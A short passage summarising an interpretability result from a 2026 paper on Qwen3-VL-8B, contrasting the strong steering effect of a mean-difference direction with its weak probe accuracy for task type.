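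*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-VL-8B, interventions along a mean-difference direction had a far larger effect than those along 100 other directions of the same length. Yet a probe restricted to that direction distinguished two kinds of task with only 54.0% accuracy, while probes restricted to random directions averaged 82.5%. The kind of task was so obvious from the wording that almost any direction carried some information about it. The mean-difference direction may control something other than the kind of task.
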